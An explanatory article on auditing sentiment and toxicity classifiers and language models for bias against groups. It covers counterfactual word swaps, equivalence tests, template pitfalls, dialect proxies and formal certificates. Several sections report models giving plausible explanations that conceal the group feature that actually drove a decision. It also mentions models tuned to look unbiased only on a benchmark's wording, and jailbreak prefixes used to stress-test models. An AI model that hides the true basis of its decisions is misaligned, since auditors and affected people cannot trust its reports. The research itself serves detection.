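The count doesn't identify which explanations are misleading, because instability probably accounts for about 15 of the 45 pairs in which the Muslim version did worse, and nobody can tell which 15. The fourth step leaves out the other 940 pairs because an explanation that doesn't mention religion may be accurate when religion made no difference. If the model returns a score instead of a label, the average counterfactual gap replaces the two counts.

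### Reasons that leave out the group

Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that language models' explanations can conceal social bias. They asked models ambiguous questions that required choosing between two people, and added weak evidence about each person, such as what they were doing or saying. A model could then choose according to a stereotype and cite the evidence as its reason.

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, give a simple example inspired by that work. They asked GPT-3.5 which of two people was better qualified to be a nurse. Across 100 responses, it chose the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped the candidates' genders but kept their ages and skills the same, it chose the other candidate, now the woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited skills and age but never gender.

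They then developed a measure that covers many features of a question at once. A feature's effect is the average change in the distribution of the model's answers when the feature changes, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the distribution stays the same. Faithfulness is the correlation, over all the features, between a feature's effect and the share of explanations that cite it as a reason. It is high when the explanations cite features with larger effects more often.

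In one question, a rich man and a low-income man help with a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with measurements while the rich man checks the oven. The model must say who is incompetent or answer "undetermined".

| Feature | GPT-3.5: effect | GPT-3.5: cited | GPT-4o: effect | GPT-4o: cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.37 | 100% | 0.03 | 100% |
| What they had signed up for | 0.04 | 2% | 0.03 | 0% |
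| Their wealth | 0.28 | 2% | 0.64 | 0% |

GPT-4o's explanations never cited the feature that mattered most, though they always cited the one that hardly mattered. Most of that 0.64 comes from GPT-4o declining to choose between the men when the question mentioned their wealth, rather than from prejudice against poor people. It almost always answered "undetermined" to the original question, citing ambiguity. When Matton and colleagues removed the mention of wealth and left the question just as ambiguous, it often chose the man who asked for help. They suspect that safety training makes the model decline to choose when a question mentions a social group.

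A language model might label a text's sentiment "neutral" more often when the text names a group. Someone who counted only negative labels could mistake this for a lack of bias, or even for favouritism.

Across 30 such questions, faithfulness was 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.56 for GPT-4o. The uncertainty ranges overlap widely, and all three models are now old. The ranking also doesn't account for what the explanations omit. GPT-3.5 scored highest, but its explanations concealed social bias more often than GPT-4o's.

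### A search that chooses its own suspects

Both of those studies tested features that someone had chosen or that a question stated openly. Arcuschin and colleagues automated the choice. Their program shows a language model 30 sample inputs and asks it for features that might affect the decision. For each feature, the program writes two versions of every input, one with the feature strengthened and one with it removed, then applies the test for unstated bias to as many as 2,500 inputs. Because it tests many features, it applies the Bonferroni correction.

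The tests covered seven models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, on decisions about hiring, loans and university admissions. All the unstated gender biases favoured women, and all the unstated racial and ethnic biases favoured minorities. The differences in acceptance rates ranged from 1.5 to 6 percentage points. The program also found biases that nobody had listed in advance, such as a preference for loan applications written in a formal tone.

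One sentence about religious affiliation changed some of Claude Sonnet 4's loan decisions. In the example from Arcuschin and colleagues, the model's reasoning describes the applicant's debt as a decisive problem in one version and as acceptable in the other, although the finances are identical. The model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed.

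To check the program, they instructed a model to favour or disfavour certain features, either openly or in secret. The program detected 34 of the 40 secret biases and correctly flagged none of the 40 open ones. It is less reliable at changing one feature at a time. A quality check discarded 42% of the proposed features, mostly to avoid rewrites that also changed something else, and some flawed rewrites probably remained.

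These decisions about applicants show that a model can give a plausible reason for a decision that depended on something else, and that its bias may be the opposite of the one a tester expects. The same models may favour different groups when labelling sentiment.

### How to read a mention or an omission

A model can mention a group and still be biased. Grok 4.1 Fast's responses mentioned demographic features far more often than the other models' did. One race-related feature appeared in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% of GPT-4.1's. In loan decisions, its responses sometimes described such features as irrelevant. The definition of unstated bias counts that as a mention, so a model can have few unstated biases because its responses often mention race, whether or not race affects its decisions.

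*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a model's reasoning can be faithful even when it doesn't mention a hint that influenced the answer. A short account of a decision has to leave things out. But someone who relies on explanations to find bias will miss any influence the explanations omit, even if they are otherwise faithful.

Comparing the two explanations in a pair can reveal more than searching each one for a mention. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, did this for hate speech with four current models (DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash). They inserted seven groups into 325 hateful templates and compared how often the models missed hate against each group. Hy4 missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about the other six groups. The difference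 for DeepSeek was 4.4 points.

Hy4 classified "I really can't stand trans people like you" as hate speech against a group. When "women" replaced "trans people", it called the statement personal dislike of an individual. A reader who saw only one of these explanations might accept it. In 30 templates, Hy4 missed the version about women but caught at least one other version, and 22 of these templates had this contrast.

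Wang and Song then added to the prompt a definition that lists sex as a protected characteristic. The gap for women fell only to 6.7 points, which could be due to chance. But the definition doesn't list immigration status, and Hy4's gap for immigrants grew from 2.9 to 6.7 points. Its explanations for 13 new misses included the fact that immigrants weren't on the list. The stated reason was probably accurate in those cases, because the misses appeared after the researchers added the list.

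The tone of an explanation can be biased too. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) examined texts in which language models explained unfavourable decisions, and scored their tone from −1 to 1 by counting positive and negative words. In one dataset, explanations about girls averaged 0.44 and those about boys averaged 0.36. When the researchers relabelled the girls as boys, the girls' average fell to 0.36, and when they withheld the sex, the difference between the two groups disappeared. A sentiment classifier run on such texts would also pick up this difference.

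### What happens when language models label sentiment

Kardkovács and colleagues gave their chatbot-written test sentences to three small language models as well as the 14 ordinary sentiment models. The table shows the percentage of cases in which changing the group altered the label or moved the score by more than 0.2.

| Identity | Average of the 14 ordinary models | Phi-3-mini | Mistral-7B | DeepSeek-R1 (1.5B version) |
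|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disability | 20.5 | 2.8 | 5.6 | 10.4 |
| Sexual orientation | 17.2 | 19.2 | 21.8 | 9.6 |
| Religion | 17.0 | 13.6 | 10.2 | 7.2 |
| Nationality | 14.4 | 11.6 | 17.1 | 6.1 |
| Age | 11.0 | 10.2 | 4.4 | 5.8 |

The language models reacted much less to disability terms but not consistently less to terms for sexual orientation or nationality. As before, the rates don't show which group scored lower. The smallest model's low rates may also mean that it responds weakly to wording in general.

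Larger models can be more biased than smaller ones. In *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025) had seven models, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3-70B, judge the sentiment toward a politician in 450 news sentences. They inserted 1,319 names into each sentence and ran the test in six languages, which produced nearly 25 million labels. The models gave more positive labels to politicians on the left and centre and more negative labels to those on the right and far right. Within a model family, both tendencies were stronger in the larger models.

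This result suggests that the labels reflect what a model has learned about a person as well as what the sentence expresses. It isn't evidence about social groups, because these names belong to individuals with public records. When the researchers used invented names matched for gender, birth year and country, the labels still varied from name to name, but less.

The main results in *Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models* (Herbert, Sun and colleagues, 2025) are close to what chance would produce, although the paper is presented as a study of bias. The researchers made male and female versions of 1,000 descriptions of people in photographs and had six models choose from 26 emotions. Only four of 155 comparisons between men and women were significant at the 0.05 level, and about eight would be if gender made no difference. None of the four came from GPT-5-mini, the newest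 model tested.

However, they compared only how often each emotion occurred in total, so opposite changes in individual pairs could have cancelled out.

Small models also gave mixed results on the emotion sentences that Kiritchenko and Mohammad wrote in 2018. *No LLM is Free From Bias* (2025) reports average intensity scores for nine anger-related words. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored women higher on seven of them and men higher on two, with an average difference of about 2 points. A much smaller model scored men 24 points higher for "displeasing" but 3 points lower for "irritated". The models' answers were partly random, so differences on single words are hard to interpret.

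The broadest recent test, Törnberg's (2026) *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, covers personal traits rather than sentiment. Törnberg inserted names into 211 short self-introductions and asked 19 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, 39 yes-or-no questions about the person. Effects were small and conflicting on the questions closest to sentiment. Compared with White names, Black names raised the share of "aggressive" answers by 1.2 percentage points on average, while Arab names lowered the share of "angry" answers by 2.4 points.

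The largest effect of a name favoured a minority, with all 19 models more likely to call a person hireable when the name was Arab, by 7.6 points on average. Törnberg suggests that developers have overcorrected for hiring discrimination because it is the best-known form of discrimination. Only 116 of the 2,964 combinations of model, question and group showed a significant difference.

All of these studies collected labels or scores without checking the models' reasons, so they can't show whether the name or group that changed an answer would have appeared in the model's explanation.

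### Why attributions are harder to use after reasoning

Many current models write out a line of reasoning before they answer. The probability of a label then depends on two steps:

P(label | text) = Σ P(reasoning | text) × P(label | text, reasoning)

The sum runs over every reasoning the model might write. An identity term can affect the first factor (the probability of the reasoning), the second (the probability of the label given that reasoning), or both. An attribution for the final label that holds the reasoning fixed measures only the effect on the second factor.

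Suppose a model labels a short message about a neighbour, and its reasoning refers to tension 40% of the time if the neighbour is Muslim and 20% of the time if the neighbour is Christian. Whatever the religion, the label is negative with probability 0.9 if the reasoning refers to tension and 0.1 if it doesn't. The probability of a negative label is then 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.42 for the Muslim neighbour and 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26 for the Christian one, a counterfactual gap of 0.16. But with the reasoning held fixed, the identity term has no effect on the label, so its attribution is zero and the effect is attributed to the word "tension" instead.

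Occlusion can include the first step if the model writes new reasoning after each deletion. Since the reasoning varies from run to run, a tester might need 50 runs per version. Deleting each word of a 20-word message in turn gives 21 versions, counting the original, so the test would take 1,050 runs. A word swap would take only 100 because it compares two versions.

Gradient methods also have trouble because the model picks whole words as it reasons. A tiny change in the input usually leaves the chosen word the same but sometimes switches it to another, so gradients can't be traced smoothly from the label back to the input. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* adds that gradient methods are nearly impossible to use because these models are so large and many companies keep theirs secret. In hate-speech tests by Wang and colleagues, attributions predicted word-swap gaps less well for prompted models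 than for BERT.

### Looking for the group inside the model

Researchers with access to a model's internals can look for its representation of a group instead of relying on its explanations. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, did this for race and gender in hiring decisions. The models they tested favoured Black and female candidates by up to 12 percentage points when the prompt included realistic details about a company, and the models' neutral-sounding explanations didn't reveal the bias.

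Karvonen and Marks averaged the network's activations (the lists of numbers that represent each word at each layer) for texts about each of two groups, such as Black and White people, and calculated

d = (m₁ − m₂) / s

where m₁ and m₂ are the two averages and s is the typical variation of each number. They scaled d to a length of 1, which gives a direction u. The position of an activation v along this direction is v · u, and the midpoint between the groups is b = (m₁ · u + m₂ · u)/2. While the model reads a new text, they move every activation to that midpoint:

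v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

If one group averages 5 along the direction and the other averages −1, the midpoint is 2. The change sets every activation's position along this direction to 2 and leaves the rest of the activation the same, so the direction no longer separates the groups.

Karvonen and Marks designed their method to reduce bias, and it brought the differences below 2.5 percentage points in every test, usually below 1. It also helps detect bias, because it can show which property of a word caused a gap. They added a college alumni group to résumés without names, using either historically Black institutions (Howard and Morehouse) or mostly White ones (Georgetown and Emory). A gap between the two kinds of college could reflect race, prestige or academic focus. The gap shrank considerably when Karvonen and Marks neutralised the race direction, which they had derived from unrelated texts.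 This is good evidence that the models were responding to race, although no résumé mentioned it.

A tester could do the same with a sentiment prompt by measuring the counterfactual gap before and after the change. Neutralising some random directions too would be a useful check, since any disturbance might shrink the gap by making the model less sensitive to wording. If the gap remains, the model may still be using information about the group, because one direction may not capture everything the model represents about it.

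The change can also damage the model. It lowered scores on a general knowledge test by less than half a percentage point for Gemma-2 and Mistral, but by 1 to 3.7 points for Gemma-3. Making the change also requires the model's activations, which outsiders can get for downloadable models like these but not for commercial services such as GPT-4o.

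## Why does passing these tests not certify a model as unbiased?

Suppose a developer tries a sentiment classifier on 300 counterfactual pairs, and both texts of every pair get the same label. If the true share of pairs with different labels is p, the probability of seeing none in 300 independent pairs is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

A classifier that fails on 1% of pairs (p = 1%) has a 0.049 probability of passing, so it would pass about one such test in 20. At 95% confidence, passing therefore rules out only failure rates above about 1%. If a company classifies 200,000 messages a year that mention the group, a 1% failure rate means 2,000 labels that depend on the identity term. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit on the failure rate after n pairs without a failure is 3/n, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 pairs.

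### Thousands of sentences from ten templates

The formula assumes that the pairs are independent, and pairs from the same template usually aren't. If a classifier handles "I saw ___ in the market" correctly for one name, it will probably do so for the next. A standard correction estimates how many independent pairs a set is worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of pairs, m is the number of pairs per template, and ρ is the correlation between results from the same template. Suppose 3,000 pairs come from ten templates with 300 pairs each, and ρ is 0.3. The effective number is 3,000/90.7, or 33. After no failures, the upper limit is then about 9% instead of 0.1%. (Labels that never change give no estimate of ρ, but the differences in scores do.)

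Standard errors that account for dependence can be more than three times the usual ones, according to Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), as cited in *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing language models. Tripling the standard error is equivalent to having a ninth as many independent sentences.

*Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026) used two checks for this problem. One repeats the analysis with each template left out in turn, and the other repeatedly draws whole templates at random and records how much the result varies. The main results held up. But neither check makes up for having few templates, so a tester who wants a narrow range has to write more of them or use real texts.

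### "No significant difference" is not "no difference"

A significance test assumes there is no gap unless the data provide enough evidence of one. With few sentences, there is little evidence either way, so the classifier passes. Some of the 2018 systems passed the gender test on a smaller set of sentences for this reason, although their gaps were no smaller.

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The tester first states a margin, the largest average gap that would be acceptable. The classifier passes only if the data rule out gaps beyond the margin in either direction. In the usual version, this means that the whole 90% confidence interval for the average gap must lie inside the margin. Here are three invented audits, with gaps that typically vary by 0.15 from pair to pair and a margin of ±0.02:

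| Independent pairs | Average gap | 90% interval | Significant at 0.05? | Passes the equivalence test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | −0.030 | −0.066 to 0.006 | No | No |
| 1,000 | −0.005 | −0.013 to 0.003 | No | Yes |
| 10,000 | −0.005 | −0.0075 to −0.0025 | Yes | Yes |

The first classifier would pass an ordinary significance test even though its average gap could be three times the margin, while the third would fail despite its tiny gap.

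Whether a classifier passes depends on the margin the tester chooses. *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a testing framework but leaves the thresholds to the tester. A shift of 0.02 may not matter to a hotel reading individual messages, but it could matter to a researcher comparing averages over thousands of posts. The tester should fix the margin before seeing the results, because afterwards it is easy to find one that the classifier meets. Large gaps in opposite directions can also cancel out and leave the average inside the margin, so the tester should set a separate limit on the share of pairs with a large gap.

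Comparing word swaps with harmless edits can lead to the same mistake. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the language model DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. When they paraphrased one sentence instead, it changed 14.1%. They reasonably conclude that the gender swaps are not evidence of a special sensitivity to gender, but the result doesn't rule one out. A rough calculation that treats the two rates as independent puts the difference between −2.4 and 4.0 percentage points, so gender could still account for up to four extra changed answers per hundred questions.

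Erratic models are also more likely to pass this kind of comparison. If paraphrases change 30% of a model's labels, an effect of gender has to be large to stand out. Counting changed labels also misses a drop in probability from 0.95 to 0.85, and Yang and colleagues found that measures based on the probabilities were much better at detecting effects. When they applied their approach to predicting occupations from biographies, they did find clear gender bias.

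### The wording of the test sentences

Even a large test with a stated margin covers only the terms, languages and kinds of sentence in it, and a small change of wording can change the result. In *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022) wrote 40 variations on the seven templates with emotion words from the Equity Evaluation Corpus. For instance, "The situation makes ___ feel ___" became "___ is feeling ___ due to the situation". They compared a RoBERTa sentiment classifier's scores for men and women on each template.

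The classifier scored men significantly higher on six of the original templates and showed no significant difference on the seventh. Thirteen of the 40 variations gave a different result from their original. In nine the difference was no longer significant, in three it became significant, and in one it reversed. In total, 11 variations showed no significant difference, so a tester who used only one of those would have passed the classifier.

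Some of these changes are smaller than they look, because a gap just above the significance threshold and one just below it get different verdicts. The direction of the gap was fairly stable, with 28 variations favouring men and one favouring women. A varied set of templates would therefore have given the right general picture of this classifier, while a single template might not have.

Rewording also changed the kind of error a toxicity classifier seemed to make. On the measure that Seshadri and colleagues used, the differences between identity terms fell from 7.69 to 5.78 for false positives and rose from 1.22 to 2.77 for missed toxic comments. *The Tail Wagging the Dog* (2022), an independent study with more models and more varied sentences, reports consistent findings.

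Templates can exaggerate a difference as well as miss one. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) found that the distance between two groups in language models' internal representations roughly halved when natural paraphrases replaced the templates. This result may not hold for a classifier's scores.

Some test sentences are flawed. Seshadri and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which Blodgett and colleagues examined four bias benchmarks and found unstated assumptions, ambiguities and inconsistencies, including a lack of clarity about what the benchmarks measure. Such flaws can produce false passes as well as false alarms. If both versions of a sentence are garbled, a classifier may give both the same middling score, and the pair adds a gap of zero to the average without testing for bias.

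Developers can also tune a model to a public benchmark. *Seeing Is Locating* (2026), a study of how language models rate places and the people who live there, points out that such a model might look unbiased only under the benchmark's exact wording. The researchers tested two commercial models with the original wording and four alternatives, and found no sign of such tuning. But when they asked one of the models, GPT-6 Luna, to rate how intelligent people are at given coordinates, it refused 10% of the time with the original wording and 61% with the scale reversed. If a tester leaves out refusals, the two versions of the test cover very different sets of answers.

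Real texts expose problems that templates don't. Borkan and colleagues tested an early version of Google's Perspective toxicity model and a later one whose developers had tried to reduce its bias. On template sentences, the later version separated toxic from harmless sentences almost perfectly for every identity term. On real comments it did worse, and the results differed more between groups. The improvement over the early version was clear mainly in comments under 100 characters, because the developers had focused on short comments when they added training data. Most templates are also short, so template tests would have overstated the improvement.

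In that study, the terms with the worst results on templates belonged to the groups that also had the worst results in the real comments, so a failure on templates is still a good reason to look further. A pass means little unless the test includes varied wordings, real texts of different lengths, and some sentences that the developer has never seen.

### Dialect and other proxies

A classifier can ignore every identity term and still score texts by or about a group lower because it responds to a proxy, which is another feature, such as dialect or topic, that carries information about group membership. Swapping "Black" for "White" leaves the dialect of a sentence unchanged, so a classifier that penalises the dialect can still have a counterfactual gap of zero. *Position* (2026), a paper on fairness tests for generative models, lists names, hobbies and visual cues as other features from which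 models infer a person's group.

Resende, Nery and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods*, looked for this problem with African American English. One of their examples compares "I can't forget you" with "Cant fuhgit you", neither of which mentions a group. On a scale from −1 to 1, the sentiment tool Flair scored the first at 0.996 and the second at 0.911, while VADER and TextBlob scored both as 0. The toxicity score from Detoxify rose from 0.03 for the first to 0.76 for the second.

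They then counted expressions from a dictionary of African American English in tweets, spoken film reviews and interviews, and estimated how these expressions affect the scores when grammar and types of words, such as swear words, stay the same. The results for sentiment were mixed:

| Tool | Tweets | Film reviews | Interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| VADER | More negative | More negative | No significant effect |
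| TextBlob | No significant effect | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| Flair | No significant effect | No significant effect | More negative |

In all three collections, by contrast, Perspective gave higher toxicity scores to texts with more of these expressions, so the evidence of dialect bias is stronger for toxicity than for sentiment.

Resende and colleagues also searched for pairs of sentences with similar meanings but opposite, extreme scores. In the interviews, the more negative or more toxic sentence contained more of the expressions in 187 of 243 pairs and fewer in 30. In the film reviews, it contained more in 272 of 568 pairs and fewer in 209. These counts combine results from sentiment and toxicity tools, and two sentences on the same subject may still express different feelings.

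The dictionary is also imprecise. The African American speakers in the interviews used 0.96 of its expressions per sentence and the white speakers used 0.97, so the count hardly distinguishes the two groups. Many of the expressions are evidently common in other varieties of English. A tester could get better evidence by having speakers of the dialect write both versions of each sentence, much as the Bengali audit did with its two words for water.

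Topics can also act as proxies for identity terms. *Discovering and Mitigating Indirect Bias in Attention-Based Model Explanations* distinguishes direct bias, where a model relies on the identity term, from indirect bias, where it relies on words associated with the group. In its example, developers have trained a hate-speech classifier not to rely on "Muslim", but it still flags a sentence saying that people who bomb are not always followers of the Quran, because it gives too much weight to "quran".

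Its method for finding such words uses a second model, trained to predict the group from the text. For each text, the method lists the most important words according to each model, for example the top 20%, and divides the number of words on both lists by the number on at least one. A large overlap suggests that the classifier relies on the words that reveal the group.

The overlap needs a baseline, because two random halves of a text's words already have an expected overlap of about a third. Overlap also doesn't show that the model is wrong to rely on the shared words. For example, "broken" may help a model guess that a guest uses a wheelchair, if such guests often write about broken lifts, but it is still a good sign of a complaint. The method estimates importance from attention weights, which predicted word-swap gaps poorly for some models in the tests by Wang and colleagues.

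Developers can also train a model so that its explanations look clean while the bias remains.

### Equal scores, unequal errors

Checking whether a lower score for texts about a group is a mistake requires real texts with reliable labels. The group error gap, which is the difference in error rates between real texts that mention different groups, can be large even when every counterfactual gap is zero.

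Suppose an invented classifier ignores the word "deaf" completely, so replacing it with "tall" never changes a score. But the classifier has learned that "alarm" is a bad sign in hotel reviews. Deaf guests often mention vibrating alarms, including in reviews that praise them. Here are its scores for 16 reviews:

| Reviews | Scores |
|---|---|
| Other guests, positive | 0.90, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60 |
| Other guests, negative | 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 |
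| Deaf guests, positive | 0.75, 0.55, 0.35, 0.25 |
| Deaf guests, negative | 0.45, 0.28, 0.15, 0.05 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier labels all the other guests' reviews correctly but mislabels half of the deaf guests' positive reviews. The error rates for positive reviews therefore differ by 50 percentage points between the two groups, even though the classifier would pass any word-swap test of "deaf".

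These figures depend on the threshold. Borkan and colleagues therefore propose measures that don't need one. Three of them are versions of the AUC, the probability that a random positive text scores higher than a random negative one. In the example they work out as follows:

- **Positive and negative reviews by deaf guests:** the positive one scores higher in 13 of 16 combinations, an AUC of 0.81.
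- **Positive reviews by deaf guests, negative reviews by others:** also 13 of 16, or 0.81. Some satisfied deaf guests score below dissatisfied other guests.
- **Positive reviews by others, negative reviews by deaf guests:** 16 of 16, or 1.0. The classifier doesn't mistake deaf guests' complaints for praise.

The remaining two measures, called average equality gaps, compare texts with the same label. The one for positive reviews is

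½ − P(another guest's positive review scores higher than a deaf guest's)

The metric ranges from −0.5 to 0.5, and zero means that neither group tends to score higher. The other guest's review scores higher in 14 of 16 combinations, so the result is 0.5 − 0.875, or −0.375. For negative reviews it is only −0.06, which confirms that the problem mainly affects reviews by satisfied deaf guests.

The developer could try to fix the errors by adding 0.2 to the score of every review that contains "deaf". The classifier would then miss only one of the four positive reviews, but it would label one of the negative reviews positive, and the word would have a counterfactual gap of 0.2. Training on swapped copies led to a similar conflict in the tests by Wang and colleagues. The two texts in an asymmetric pair deserve different scores, so the gap between them should not be zero.

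Group measures can also miss bias. Borkan and colleagues describe a case that none of their five measures detects. One group's scores spread more widely than everyone else's, but they have the same averages and never fall on the wrong side of the threshold. If a hotel answers only the lowest-scoring messages, that spread affects who gets an answer. All five measures also assume that the labels are right. If annotators read deaf guests' reviews as more negative than they are, a classifier that copies their mistakes will have no error gap.

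### What a formal certificate guarantees

Some researchers use proof instead of testing. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) wanted to guarantee that a sentiment classifier labels a film review correctly no matter which words are replaced with similar ones. The median review in their collection has 10³¹ possible versions, far too many to test.

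Interval bound propagation calculates the lowest and highest values that each step of the classifier could produce. For example, an invented classifier might add up word weights and a constant of −0.5, and label a sentence positive if the total is above zero. In the sentence "The waitress was lovely", the allowed words are "waitress" (−0.1) or "waiter" (0.2), and "lovely" (1.4) or "pleasant" (0.9), while the other words have a weight of zero. The lowest possible total is −0.1 + 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.3, and the highest is 0.2 + 1.4 − 0.5 = 1.1. Both are above zero, so all four versions are positive. Two such sums would also be enough to check a long review with billions of versions.

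In a neural network, the method passes such bounds from layer to layer, and they widen because they allow for combinations of values that no real text produces. Jia and colleagues therefore trained their classifiers to keep the bounds narrow. Under the most damaging substitutions they found, these classifiers labelled 75% of the reviews correctly, compared with 8% for ordinary classifiers.

The guarantee covers only the listed substitutions, which here are near-synonyms such as "films" and "movies", so a review's certificate doesn't cover replacing "gay" with "straight" unless someone adds that pair to the list. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) defines the guarantee for one network and one text at a time, so a new review needs a new calculation. The guarantee also applies to the label, not the score. In the waitress example, the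 label is always positive, but the score can be anything from 0.57 to 0.75.

The calculation doesn't scale well either. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that the calculation gives no usable result for BERT because the bounds grow exponentially with the number of layers. *SAFER* (2020) avoids this problem by averaging a classifier's predictions over many random substitutions and proving statistically, for example at the 1% significance level, that the averaged prediction won't change. That guarantee applies only to the averaged classifier, so a company that deploys the original one doesn't have it.

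A certificate over word substitutions doesn't limit the group error gap. In *Does Robustness Improve Fairness?*, Pruksachatkun, Krishna and colleagues (2021) added gender pairs such as "he" and "she" to the list of allowed substitutions and trained a toxicity classifier with interval bounds. They could certify that it labeled 91.2% of the test comments correctly under every substitution. They measured its error gap by adding up how far each group's true positive and false positive rates were from the overall rates. The gap was 0.237, less than half the ordinary classifier's 0.508 but well above zero. Training with interval bounds but without the gender pairs reduced it further, to 0.184. They suggest that the list with gender pairs helped only with comments about men and women, since it had no terms for sexual orientation or non-binary people.

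The 91.2% figure is also less impressive than it sounds, because about 92% of the comments in that collection are harmless. A classifier that labeled every comment harmless would have a certified accuracy of about 92% and an error gap of zero, but it would be useless for finding harmful comments.

A proof of this kind is often unnecessary for a single identity term, because trying every replacement on the list gives an exact answer for that text.

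### Statistical certificates

A different kind of certificate covers a whole distribution of inputs but allows some failures. Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, apply it to language models that write text. They start from prompts that differ only in the group, such as a request to complete a sentence about a man or a woman in some profession. They add the same random prefix to each prompt and have a program judge whether the responses differ in a biased way. From the results for 50 random prefixes, they calculate a 95% confidence interval for the probability of an unbiased result, using the Clopper–Pearson method, the two-sided counterpart of the calculation for 300 pairs.

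If all 50 results are unbiased, the interval runs from 0.93 to 1, so the model could still have a failure rate as high as 7%. Raising the lower limit to 0.99 would take about 370 prefixes without a failure.

The certificate depends heavily on the prefixes drawn. On the prompts about professions, Mistral-7B gave unbiased responses 100% of the time without a prefix. With prefixes of random symbols, its average interval was 0.92 to 1.0. With prefixes built from known jailbreaks, texts meant to get around a model's safety training, it was 0.22 to 0.42. All three results are correct, but only the first two come close to ordinary use, and none covers other kinds of prompts.

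The certificate also depends on the program that judges the responses. This program agreed with human judgements in 76% of cases, and the interval does not account for its mistakes, so the certificate strictly bounds only how often the program finds no bias. *Lumos* (2025), a later certification framework, also relies on an external judge. It notes that earlier work used a regard classifier, which could itself have identity-term bias. Refusals can also count as unbiased, so a model can get a good certificate partly by declining to answer.

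A sentiment classifier is easier to certify in this way because it returns a number, so no judge is needed to compare two outputs. A tester can draw real texts at random from a stated source, swap the identity term in each, and count the pairs whose scores differ by more than a stated margin. The count gives a bound on how often such differences occur for that source, those terms and that version of the classifier. The bound doesn't cover proxies, which remain in the text after the swap, or error rates, which can't be measured without labels.

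### What an audit report should specify

Readers can judge a pass only if they know what the tests could have missed. The table lists what a report should include, with invented entries for the hotel's classifier.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Model and date | Version 4.2, tested in March 2026 |
| Meaning of "negative" | The guest is dissatisfied with the hotel |
| Terms and language | "deaf" replaced with "tall" and nine other neutral adjectives, in English |
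| Source and independence | 1,000 reviews by 1,000 different guests, no templates |
| Margin, fixed in advance | Average gap within ±0.02 |
| Average gap | −0.005 (90% interval −0.013 to 0.003) |
| Large gaps | 12 reviews with a gap above 0.10, compared with 9 when one neutral adjective replaced another |
| Errors on labelled reviews | Missed 12 of 150 positive reviews by deaf guests (8%) and 60 of 1,500 by others (4%) |
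| Exclusions | 40 reviews in which the swap made no sense |
| Not tested | Other disabilities, other languages, dialects, messages sent by phone |

This classifier passes the equivalence test for the word "deaf", but it may still misread satisfied deaf guests more often than others. The difference in error rates is 4 percentage points, with a wide 95% confidence interval (about −0.5 to 8.5) because only 150 of the positive reviews came from deaf guests. The hotel could report that the word itself has almost no effect on the average score, but it would need more reviews from deaf guests to find out whether the error rates differ.
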